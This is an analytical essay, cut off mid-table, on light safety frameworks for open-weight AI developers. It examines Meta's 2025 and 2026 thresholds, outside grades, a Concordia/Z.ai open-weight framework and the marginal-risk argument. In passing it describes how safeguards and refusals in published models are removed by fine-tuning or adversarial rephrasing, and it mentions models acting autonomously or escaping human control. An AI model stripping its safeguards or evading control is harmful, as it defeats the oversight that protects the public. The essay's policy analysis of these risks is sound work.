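# Defenses of light safety frameworks for open-weight AI developers

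## Light safety frameworks and the two charges against them

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all released models this way. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's products or programming interface. Several developers of both kinds have adopted safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing their models for severe risks and deciding what to do when they find them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is the main example from a company known for open releases, and under it Meta would hold back a model only in extreme cases. Critics make two complaints about such frameworks. The first is that they would not stop any release the developer wanted to make. The second is that their defenders tend to praise openness, which doesn't show whether the framework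 constrains anyone.

### What happens when a developer publishes weights

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes weights as the numbers that determine how a model behaves by setting how much importance it gives to each aspect of its input. Training a large model means finding good values for those numbers, which is very expensive, and produces a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples.

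Open release has many benefits, and they are mostly undisputed. Even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes open release for the most capable models, lists private and local use, adaptation to neglected languages and specialist fields, reproducible research, independent auditing and less dependence on a handful of providers.

The same paper describes the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, cut off abusers, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can remove its protections, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into an agent that uses software tools, and pass it on, all without the developer knowing.

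The developer also cannot undo a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, points out that no method exists for recalling all copies of a published model. Taking down the official download page does not remove copies that other people have stored or rehosted, and a developer that finds a flaw cannot make users install the fix.

Protections shipped with the weights don't fill the gap very well. Users can switch off a separate filter and train away the refusals built into the model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers are working on models that resist this tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse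 their techniques.

A closed developer that misjudges a risk can correct the mistake after release, but an open-weight developer can't withdraw weights it has published. This is the main reason to ask more of an open-weight developer's framework than of a closed developer's. Irreversibility also benefits the researchers and small companies that rely on a published model, because nobody can later take it away from them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the lack of central monitoring makes the risks of open models harder to study. A short list of known harms is therefore less reassuring for open models than for closed ones.

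The stakes depend on how capable open-weight models are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and the gap has narrowed. If the gap stays that small, then fairly soon after closed developers judge a capability too dangerous to offer without restrictions, open-weight developers will have to decide whether to release it.

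### Where safety frameworks came from

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organization METR, traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023 and dates the first pilot to September of that year. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both appeared before the end of the year. Under such a framework, a developer names capabilities that would be dangerous, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and says in advance which safeguards or restrictions a positive result will trigger. A risk threshold is the level of assessed risk that triggers a given action.

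Sixteen organizations, including Meta and Mistral, made this an international promise in May 2024 by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the risk below the threshold. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

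The commitments let each company set its own threshold. A company could therefore adopt a light framework, with a threshold that almost no model would reach, and still comply. A light framework has high thresholds, gives the developer wide discretion and imposes few duties below the top threshold. A heavier framework, whether a company adopts it freely or a law requires it, has lower thresholds, fixed duties or outside checks. These features don't always occur together. For example, a company can describe the scenarios it fears in great detail and still reserve every decision about them for itself.

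METR counts twelve published frameworks. Some companies that signed in Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), have not published one.

### The no-constraint charge

Meta published its framework days before the French summit, and the criticism came the same week. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American policy group, credited Meta with admitting that some models may be too dangerous to release, but thought the wording negated most of that admission.

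The Center mainly objected to the word "uniquely" in Meta's thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threat scenarios. It asked what happens if another model would enable the same scenario, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon without any model. On a strict reading, either fact would keep the model under the threshold, and the wording doesn't rule out that reading.

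Its other textual objection was that a model crossed the threshold only if it had all of the enabling capabilities for a scenario. If a weapon takes five difficult steps and a group of attackers can manage four, a model that supplies the fifth makes the attack possible. The model would still be below the threshold, because it lacks the other four capabilities.

These objections show that "uniquely" is ambiguous, but on a generous reading the word would still constrain Meta quite a lot. However, Meta interprets its own document, at a time when it has a finished model and commercial reasons to release it, so it can resolve every doubtful case in favor of release. A word this unclear is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul line about being able to tell when a company has breached a threshold.

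The outcomes on Meta's list also set a high bar. One cyber outcome is the fully automated compromise of a corporate network that has every patch installed and follows best security practice. A model could do plenty of damage to ordinary, badly maintained networks without coming near that. The mitigations Meta gave as examples were thin, at least for open weights: fine-tuning, misuse filtering, screening users against sanctions lists, blocking by location, and staged release. Filtering, screening and blocking only work when users reach the model through the developer, so they don't help once someone has the weights on their own computer.

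Meta could also avoid the harshest consequence, a halt to development, by proposing a narrower use of the model, such as offering it only through a hosted service with strong filters. This is less of a loophole than it sounds for a developer of open weights, because most critics want dangerous models moved from open release to a hosted service. A framework that reliably led to that move would be a real constraint even if Meta never halted development.

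The Center's last complaint was that no American rule required Meta to keep its own promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now partly addresses this. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Such fines have little effect on a company with an undemanding framework.

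### How outside graders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks. The researchers, who work with SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, took 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and scored twelve companies from 0 to 100% on each criterion. One researcher did the first scoring for governance and another did the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments received higher scores than phrases like "we may consider".

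The paper appeared in December 2025. In its revised figures, Meta scored 21%, just above the median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Meta did comparatively well on risk modeling, because it published concrete threat scenarios, and badly on governance (15%), where it scored zero for internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. They take this as a sign that low scores may reflect companies' choices more than limits on what they can feasibly promise, though they allow that a practice that works at one company might not transfer to another. That caveat matters more for open-weight developers, because some of the points in the 54% come from measures to prevent theft of the weights, which serve no purpose once the developer has published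 them.

Meta's 21% doesn't measure how much its framework constrains the company. In the paper's original score table, Meta got 75% for its policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short, the highest mark of the twelve. Companies earn marks for having a stopping rule, whether or not it would ever trigger. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company can score well for defining thresholds that are too high to catch anything dangerous. The scores also cover only the text of the frameworks, not the companies' conduct. AI Lab Watch, which also tracks conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind on the documents alone.

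The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) looks beyond the documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Meta had replaced its 2025 framework with a new one by then. The institute averaged the experts' grades, which run from A+ to F.

| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Has published a framework |
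| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Of the five developers named at the start for their open releases, only Meta has a framework to grade. The other four got their grades for having none, so those grades aren't evidence of whether light frameworks work. The reviewers praised the threat modeling in Meta's framework, but complained that the framework narrows which risks are in scope, leaves thresholds undisclosed and gives the board no power over deployment decisions.

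The Future of Life Institute's own panel did the grading, but it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this category, so the grades are not fully independent confirmation of the earlier study. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) also points out that several panel members have serious worries about advanced AI and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject. A reader who doesn't share those worries might raise the letter grades a bit, but Mistral would still have no framework.

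However, closed developers also have weak frameworks. No company on the list scored above a C+ overall. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, as Meta had, and they found numerical thresholds rare across the industry. Stelling and colleagues likewise found that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks allow them to relax their requirements in response to what competitors do. A critic who faults Meta for a vague threshold should therefore fault closed companies for the same thing. The difference lies in the consequences of a bad decision, since closed companies can still reverse theirs.

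### The change-of-subject charge, and a test for the defenses

When Axios asked Mistral about its F, the company replied that the Index penalizes open-source efforts. It said its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that "open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power."

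This is partly a fair point about the grading. One of the 37 indicators measures whether a company stops people from fine-tuning its safeguards away, which a developer of open weights can hardly do. But such a developer can still write down which risks it tests for and what result would make it hold a model back, and Mistral promised in Seoul to do that. Its remark about concentrated power may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the document doesn't exist. This is the plainest form of the change-of-subject charge, which is that praise of openness, even if true, doesn't address the criticism.

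Defenders of light frameworks have four main replies:

- A developer should answer only for marginal risk, meaning the risk its release adds to what already exists, and so the threshold should be high. (The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) takes a related view, that frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.)
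- Published weights let outsiders examine a model and do security research that its developer would not do alone.
- Wide access keeps control over AI from collecting in a few companies.
- Heavier frameworks would entrench closed companies, because open-weight developers could not meet the requirements or could not afford to.

A defender can respond to the no-constraint charge in one of three ways. The first is to deny the charge by showing that the framework does stop something. The evidence could be wording that a real model could plausibly trigger, or a release that the developer held back or changed because of the framework.

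Alternatively, one can defend the framework by accepting most or all of the charge that it stops very little, and arguing that it shouldn't stop more. The marginal-risk reply is an example. If that reply succeeds, stopping very little is not a fault in the framework.

The remaining option is to point to some other good, such as better security research or a wider spread of power. The change-of-subject charge applies here unless the defender ties that good to the choice of threshold. Suppose someone showed that, up to a certain level of hacking ability in a model, cyber defenders with access to its weights prevent more damage than attackers with the same access cause. That would be a reason to put the threshold at that level. The claim that openness helps security would, by itself, support releasing any model, including one that Meta's own top threshold would stop, so it cannot explain why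 the threshold is where it is.

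## What the written frameworks would stop

To deny the charge that these frameworks constrain nothing, a defender has to find wording that a real model could trigger. The best candidate in the 2025 version of Meta's framework is the middle of its three thresholds. The Center for AI Policy criticized the word "uniquely", which Meta used to introduce the thresholds as a group, but only the definition of the top one depends on it.

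### Meta's thresholds in 2025

In version 1.1, dated February 3, 2025, Meta set the thresholds as follows.

| Threshold | Which models reach it | What Meta would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical: "stop development" | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Pause development, limit access to a few experts, look for mitigations |
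| High: "do not release" | The model gives significant uplift toward a threat scenario but doesn't enable all of it | Limit access to a core research team, mitigate the risk to moderate |
| Moderate: "release" | The model gives no significant uplift | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results |

A threat scenario describes how someone might bring about one of six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. Uplift is how much better people with a model do at a task than people without it.

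A model can give significant uplift without being able to carry out an attack from start to finish, so High is a much lower bar than Critical. If attackers can manage four of the five steps toward a weapon and need a model for the fifth, that model would miss Critical but meet Meta's definition of High, because it improves performance on a task needed for the catastrophe. The weak point is the testing, because a model could fit that definition without Meta ever running the uplift study that would show it. Meta's first round of evaluations checked whether all the capabilities needed for a scenario were present, and Meta said only that its closer follow-up might include uplift studies.

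Even Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety writer who was fairly hostile to Meta's framework, took "do not release" seriously. In his forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, he listed several loopholes but still read the document as mostly a statement that Meta wouldn't publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called this a meaningfully stronger commitment than they had expected from Meta.

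Meta could still release a model rated High, despite the "Do not release" rule, if it first reduced the risk to moderate. Meta also wrote that it would weigh benefits against risks for every model below Critical, which includes the High ones. The restriction therefore depended on how good the mitigations had to be. Stein-Perlman found Meta's examples of mitigations unpromising, and most of them don't work on weights that someone has already downloaded.

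Readers disagreed about whether any model could reach Critical. The Center for AI Policy worried about a strict reading of "uniquely", under which perhaps no model could. The LessWrong commenter argued that everything in High belongs in Critical, because Meta described its outcomes in terms of a given attacker, scale and cost, so any help that makes an attack cheaper enables something that was impossible at that price. Meta's definition fits the strict reading better. It required that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", and if two equally capable models are available, removing either one would not prevent the attack. The dispute matters less for an open release, since Meta would not release a model with either label until it had mitigated the risk.

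Meta also gave itself a way to move a model down from Critical. Each threat scenario covered one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so a model that completed a scenario might not have made the catastrophe possible. In that case Meta would pause, look for other barriers along the path, add any it found to the framework as new scenarios, and reassess the model. The reasoning is sound, because an attacker who still faces a barrier can't cause the catastrophe. But it means Meta would rewrite the rules after a model had failed them, while still deciding what to do with that model. This has limited effect on release, because the framework describes moving the model to High, where "do not release" still applied.

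### How a dangerous model could stay below High

The bigger problems concern which models Meta would ever rate High. The framework covered only frontier models, which its introduction defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models and its glossary as only those that exceed them. Under either definition, a model a few months behind the best closed models falls outside the framework, however dangerous it is. Open-weight developers are usually in this position. The bar also rises whenever a rival releases a better model, so an ability that would have put a model in scope one year might not do so the next.

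The list of outcomes has a similar problem. Each outcome had to be "net new", meaning that it couldn't yet be achieved at that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost with existing tools and resources. Meta reserved the right to remove outcomes that stopped qualifying. It didn't exclude other companies' AI from "existing tools", so a rival's dangerous release could have shortened the list of outcomes Meta undertook to prevent.

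Meta's definition of an uplift study made the same comparison. The control group, which doesn't get the new model, would have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Stein-Perlman called this a loophole because Meta could release its own model if an existing one, as its developer deploys it, is similarly dangerous. Someone who thinks a developer should answer only for marginal risk would call it the right comparison. Either way, "significant uplift" didn't stand for a fixed amount of danger.

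The threshold wasn't a fixed number either. Meta explained that the science of evaluation wasn't robust enough to provide definitive metrics for uplift, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. That explanation was reasonable in early 2025, and a made-up number could have been worse than none. But without a fixed number, outsiders couldn't tell when a model had crossed the threshold. Meta's framework is a clear example of the vague commitments that, according to Stelling and colleagues, limit company frameworks as a means of accountability.

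The 2025 text gave Meta a real reason to hold back weights if it was well ahead of everyone else, but very little reason if it was behind. A defender can say this is appropriate because a developer that is behind adds less risk. But the defender would then be justifying a framework that stops very little, no longer denying that it does.

### Meta's 2026 revision

On April 7, 2026, Meta published a second version of its framework under a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It ends with a change log, which makes the two versions unusually easy to compare.

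According to the log, "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both High and Critical. A model substantially contributes if it is a material factor in the outcome. This makes the Critical standard much easier to meet. The log is a bit misleading about High, because the old test there was significant uplift, and it's hard to tell whether being a material factor requires more or less than that.

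A model is now Critical if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for instance because someone might steal the weights or the model might act on its own inside the company. Meta kept "uniquely enable" as an alternative criterion, so a model is also Critical if its deployment would uniquely enable a scenario in a way that Meta can't mitigate. It removed the sentence about "this particular model" from the definition.

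The actions became more permissive, with "stop" changed to "develop with mitigations" and "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Every threshold now lets Meta proceed once it has validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The 2025 text had much the same exception, so the main change is to the default. Meta used to promise to keep a High model inside the company unless it mitigated the risk, and now it promises to mitigate the risk as it moves toward deployment. The Critical threshold was arguably weakened more, since the table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" and doesn't define those levels. Elsewhere in the document, though, Meta does require safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate before development continues.

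How much this permits depends on what Meta accepts as a sufficient mitigation. Its illustrative standard for biology uses BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses to provide information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks, so it could pass while giving unsafe answers to one in five plain prompts and three in five adversarial ones. Meta says it may raise the figures for riskier models or deployments. These rates might be tolerable for a closed model, where monitoring and account bans back up the refusals. Refusals at these rates would be very weak as the only barrier, because an attacker can rephrase the question and ask again.

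Meta's new text makes open release harder to justify. When Meta tests a closed model's mitigations, it assumes attackers who reach the model through an interface and try to trick it. For open weights, it says it would also consider attackers who can change the model's behavior by training it further. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it will also train the model in the dangerous domain to estimate how capable anyone could make it. In 2025, Meta promised only to account for tools and other enhancements that attackers might add, and it listed fine-tuning as one of its own mitigations.

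Since an attacker can undo refusals with a little fine-tuning, Meta has no obvious way to bring an open model down from High to moderate risk. "Deploy with mitigations" therefore permits a closed release but, for now, in effect prohibits an open one. This is the best textual evidence that a light framework can stop a release.

This reading has some gaps. Meta wants mitigations to withstand attacks that are "realistic given the deployment strategy and threat scenario", and several of its biological scenarios involve attackers of low or moderate skill. It could argue that such people can't retrain a large model, though they wouldn't have to if somebody more skilled retrained it and posted the result. The BioTIER standard also refers to a "typical" set of attacks without specifying whether the set includes retraining. If Meta ran the refusal test only on unmodified weights and counted a pass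 as enough for open release, the framework would lose most of its strictness. That would be hard to reconcile with Meta's own account of open-weight attackers, but its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision, and no outsider has to agree.

Meta does now promise, however, to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release. The report will include the evaluation results, the mitigations, the reasons for the decision, and, for biology, a list of the attacks it used. Meta also promises to update the report if it later opens a model that it first released closed. An outside reader could then at least see whether anyone had tried retraining the model.

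### Scope and numbers in the 2026 text

Meta fixed several of the provisions that could keep a dangerous model rated below High. A model now counts as frontier if it is likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models, even if it trails competitors' models. It also counts if it is at least as advanced as a model that Meta has found could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 computing operations. A new flagship model from a developer that trails its competitors will usually meet one of these conditions.

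Meta also redefined "net new". An outcome now qualifies if nobody can achieve it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, so a rival's dangerous model no longer disqualifies it. But Meta didn't change its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group still has existing AI models. The framework therefore judges whether an outcome is new against a world without general-purpose AI, but measures a model's uplift against the AI that people already have.

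Meta has also lowered the threshold for its cyber outcomes. The network in the main attack scenario previously had to be fully patched and protected by best practice, but now it needs only ordinary security for that kind of environment. But the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta now measures the attacker's savings in time and money against a world without frontier AI, whereas the 2025 text used black-market prices.

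Meta also replaced some of its expert judgment on cybersecurity with numerical thresholds. Testers give the model simple hacking exercises and let it try each one ten times. If it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates its risk Moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't deploy it until it has finished harder tests. A model is High if, for example, it breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alert, or produces a working exploit for a critical vulnerability in popular software.

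Existing models can do the last of these. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. If Meta trained a model with the same ability, it would find it very hard to avoid rating the model High. The threshold therefore covers an ability that models already have, which matters for the charge that the framework imposes no constraint.

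Meta is less definite about what would follow from that rating. For a model that reaches the cyber threshold, it promises to study how much the ability helps defenders compared with attackers, and to consider giving defenders, such as major software providers, access first. The case for light frameworks needs this kind of link between openness and thresholds. But Meta doesn't specify what result would justify publishing the weights, so the study could support almost any decision.

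The revision also adds loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The Center for AI Policy had criticized the 2025 text for covering only misuse. The illustrative numbers are again undemanding: at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test for misaligned behavior by AI agents. Meta thinks this risk is about equally likely with any deployment, including internal use, so it matters little to the choice between open and closed release.

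### A framework written for open weights

Meta applies the same thresholds to open and closed models and distinguishes between them only when it tests the mitigations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) argues instead that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability if its developer is going to publish the weights. Tse, Galeev and their colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specializes in AI safety, and at Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

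They reach this conclusion by looking at four dimensions of risk:

- **Deployment environment.** Anyone can run an open model anywhere, without central monitoring, so the same capability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody catches.
- **Threat source.** Publication exposes the model to everyone at once, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's own. A skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for people who couldn't have done it themselves.
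- **Enabling capability.** The developer should assess what a well-resourced outsider could get from the model after fine-tuning it. For a closed model, it can assess the product as it actually runs, with refusals and monitoring in place.
- **Societal resilience.** This is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better cybersecurity or screening of DNA orders.

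A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Openness affects both sides of that comparison, because defenders can adapt published weights to their own needs. Tse and colleagues accept that this could justify higher thresholds over time, if defenses improve faster than the models and attackers' access to them. The threat-source argument is the most convincing of the four, partly because it refutes the idea that unskilled attackers are harmless if they can't retrain a model. Tse and colleagues' resilience argument is awkward because it puts the same model above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but published weights go to every society, including the least prepared.

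The results sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, provided that even uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions pose a broadly acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, it chooses a more limited option, such as a staged release, a hosted service, or structured access, which gives vetted outsiders deeper access to a model without publishing its weights. The authors' example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones release. Most cases fall outside the green zone because of safeguard durability, meaning how well a model's refusals and other protections survive modification. The authors consider this durability poor with current methods.

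This is a heavier standard than either of Meta's, at least in outline, but it gives few details. The authors don't say how much lower the thresholds for open weights should be, and they recommend a holistic judgment over a separate test for each dimension. They take the boundary of the red zone from version 2.0 of a general framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, so a developer with only the open-weight document wouldn't know where the red lines lie. In the Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied the first version to seven areas of risk, red lines are intolerable thresholds and yellow lines are early warning indicators.

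Tse and colleagues also tie the amount of testing to how an open model compares with the best closed ones. They want the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for models that exceed the closed frontier, standardized evaluation for those level with it, and simpler checks for those well below it. This saves effort where a release probably adds little risk. But it has the same weakness as Meta's 2025 scope, because once the frontier itself is dangerous, a model well below it can still be dangerous too. Tse and colleagues partly recognize this. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and tell developers to review their thresholds periodically.

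The framework's text binds nobody, because it only recommends what developers should do. Z.ai employees helped write it, but it doesn't commit Z.ai to applying the zones to its next model, and it doesn't make anyone at the company responsible for deciding. Under the framework, developers should weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit, and those with different tolerances for risk are expected to reach different conclusions about the same model. The Future of Life Institute had recommended in July that Z.ai publish a full safety framework and governance structure. Outsiders can now compare Z.ai's releases with the published advice, so ignoring it could at least be embarrassing. Meta's text sets lower standards, but Meta wrote it as a set of promises about its own models.

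### One model under each framework

An invented case shows how much the differences matter. Suppose that a developer finishes a new model, its most capable so far, which knows enough biology to give novices significant help toward a known weapon. A closed rival has the same underlying ability but refuses to share it. Researchers give groups of novices a set of relevant tasks and get these results (all of the numbers are made up):

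| What the novices can use | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Textbooks and the internet | 10% |
| The same, plus the closed rival as sold | 12% |
| The same, plus the closed rival with its safeguards bypassed | 40% |
| The same, plus the new model with its refusals intact | 12% |
| The same, plus the new model after someone removes its refusals | 40% |

Under the framework of Tse and colleagues, the last row is the one that counts. A maliciously fine-tuned version of the new model is dangerous, so the model can't be green. Whether it is yellow or red depends on the biological red line in the companion document. Either way, the developer shouldn't publish the weights yet, though it could offer a hosted version if the model is yellow. The rival makes little difference. Tse and colleagues treat the added risk as minimal when an open model merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible,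 but help behind working safeguards is not very accessible. The developer would not break any promise by ignoring the framework.

Suppose the developer is Meta in late 2026. The model is in scope because it is more capable than Meta's earlier ones, and the weapon stays on the list because Meta disregards general-purpose AI when it decides what is net new. The increase from 10% to 40% makes the model a material factor on any ordinary reading. Meta could still run an uplift study in which the control group used the bypassed rival, and find no uplift. That wouldn't rule the model out as a material factor, since two models can each be one in the same kind of attack. The model should therefore be rated High. Meta could sell access to it with refusals that meet the 80% and 40% standard, but it couldn't publish the weights, because the attackers it assumes for open releases would bring the figure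 back to 40%.

Meta's 2025 text allows several outcomes. The glossary excludes the model from the framework because it only equals its rival, but the introduction includes it. If the framework does cover the model, its rating depends on which version of the rival the control group uses. Compared with the rival as sold, the unprotected model gives 28 points of uplift, which is surely significant. Meta would then rate it High and keep it inside the company until it had mitigated the risk, though Meta has not committed to safeguards that survive retraining. Compared with the rival with its safeguards bypassed, the model gives no uplift, so Meta would rate it Moderate and could publish the weights.

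## The marginal-risk argument for high thresholds

Meta's 2025 text could have let the invented model through because a rival with its safeguards bypassed helped novices just as much. A defender of light frameworks can call that the right result, for these reasons:

1. A developer should answer only for the risk that its release adds.
2. People who want to cause harm can already get comparable capabilities elsewhere.
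3. Withholding the model therefore buys little safety, and it forfeits the benefits of open release.
4. So a framework should require withholding only in extreme cases, which means that its thresholds should be high.

The first three claims support measuring a model against the alternatives, but they don't establish how much added risk to accept. A release that adds very little risk will pass a low threshold for added risk as easily as a high one. To justify a high threshold, a defender needs another premise, such as that the benefits of openness justify a substantial added risk, or that the tests are so noisy that a low threshold would block many harmless models.

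A defender who discounts a model's risks for what is already available must discount its benefits in the same way. If a comparable open-weight model already exists, most people who would have benefited from the new one can use the old one, so withholding the new one forfeits little. If only closed models are comparable, open release brings much larger benefits, but it also puts the capability beyond any developer's monitoring for the first time.

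### The six-step method

The argument's main source is a position paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities and nonprofits, and one worked at Meta. They asked how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow, and proposed six steps for answering this about one kind of misuse at a time:

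1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Work out how much of this harm would happen without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** These include technical ones, such as spam filters, and legal ones.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Given the existing risks and defenses, find out what open models add.
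5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can improve their methods, sometimes by using open models themselves.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Examples include how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and patch the flaws. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone or laptop, so there is no realistic way to stop them spreading.

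The method is therefore not biased toward release. The 2024 answer about software vulnerabilities also depended on the explicit assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Models can now write working exploits without human guidance, so that assumption needs rechecking before anyone applies the answer to a new release.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may be right about everything it covers, but doesn't show on its own that open models increase the risk. It also doesn't show that the added risk is small, which defenders of open release can easily forget.

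The paper doesn't argue for high thresholds. It describes its method as an incomplete basis for release decisions, because the method has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and can't account for unforeseen risks.

### From consensus to "one approach"

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the expert review, describes a "high-level consensus" that had emerged since May 2024 that people should evaluate the risks of openness in terms of marginal risk. The report bases this on proportionality, since a restriction that prevents no additional harm has drawbacks and no benefit.

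The same passage says that before using marginal risk, companies or regulators must establish a stable level of tolerable risk to compare it with. Otherwise, they could accept one small increase after another until somebody released an unacceptably dangerous model. A defender who cites the consensus has to accept this condition too, which is demanding because a stable limit on total risk can stop a release that adds only a little.

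The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about marginal risk, describing it as "one approach" and as complex in practice because the effect of a release depends on context and is hard to estimate in advance. It also repeats the warning that small increases in risk can add up. A developer can't cite this edition as an endorsement of high thresholds, though the change of wording doesn't prove that the experts changed their minds. The report says the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, but safety frameworks exist to deal with dangerous models.

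### Added risk and unique enablement

Marginal risk is a difference between two expected values:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

For a simple threat, expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. Suppose 1,000 groups attempt an attack each year, and 0.1% of attempts succeed without the model and 0.15% with it. The expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.5 a year. If each success kills 10,000 people, the release adds 5,000 expected deaths a year.

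This model passes Meta's 2025 test because it doesn't "uniquely enable" the attack. Attackers were already expected to succeed about once a year without it. But the release raises the chance of at least one success in a year from about 63% to about 78%, which makes it a terrible release by the standard of marginal risk.

A model can also add little risk even when it uniquely enables a weapon. Suppose that nobody could build a second weapon without the model, and that ten groups try each year with its help, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The model then adds only 0.01 expected successes a year. If the two weapons are equally deadly, that is one-fiftieth of the risk that the model adds in the first case.

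So marginal risk can't justify a threshold of unique enablement. A developer concerned with marginal risk would count how many additional attacks succeed, whether or not they were possible before. Meta's 2025 High threshold, significant uplift, came closer to measuring this than its Critical threshold did. "Substantially contribute", Meta's main test since 2026, also fits the example of 1,000 attempts better, since a third of the successes now depend on the model. But it doesn't measure added risk either, because a later model that adds none can still be a material factor.

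An uplift study estimates only the change in the chance of success, but the formula also includes the number of attempts, which a release can change. If publicity about the model attracted another 200 groups, expected successes would rise to 1.8, and the release would have added 0.8 instead of 0.5.

### Choosing the baseline

The result depends heavily on what "without it" means. Here are some invented figures for the same 1,000 attempts, where the new model always brings expected successes to 1.5:

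| Baseline | Expected successes without the release | Successes the release adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world before modern AI | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A fixed past date, when models were weaker | 1.1 | 0.4 |
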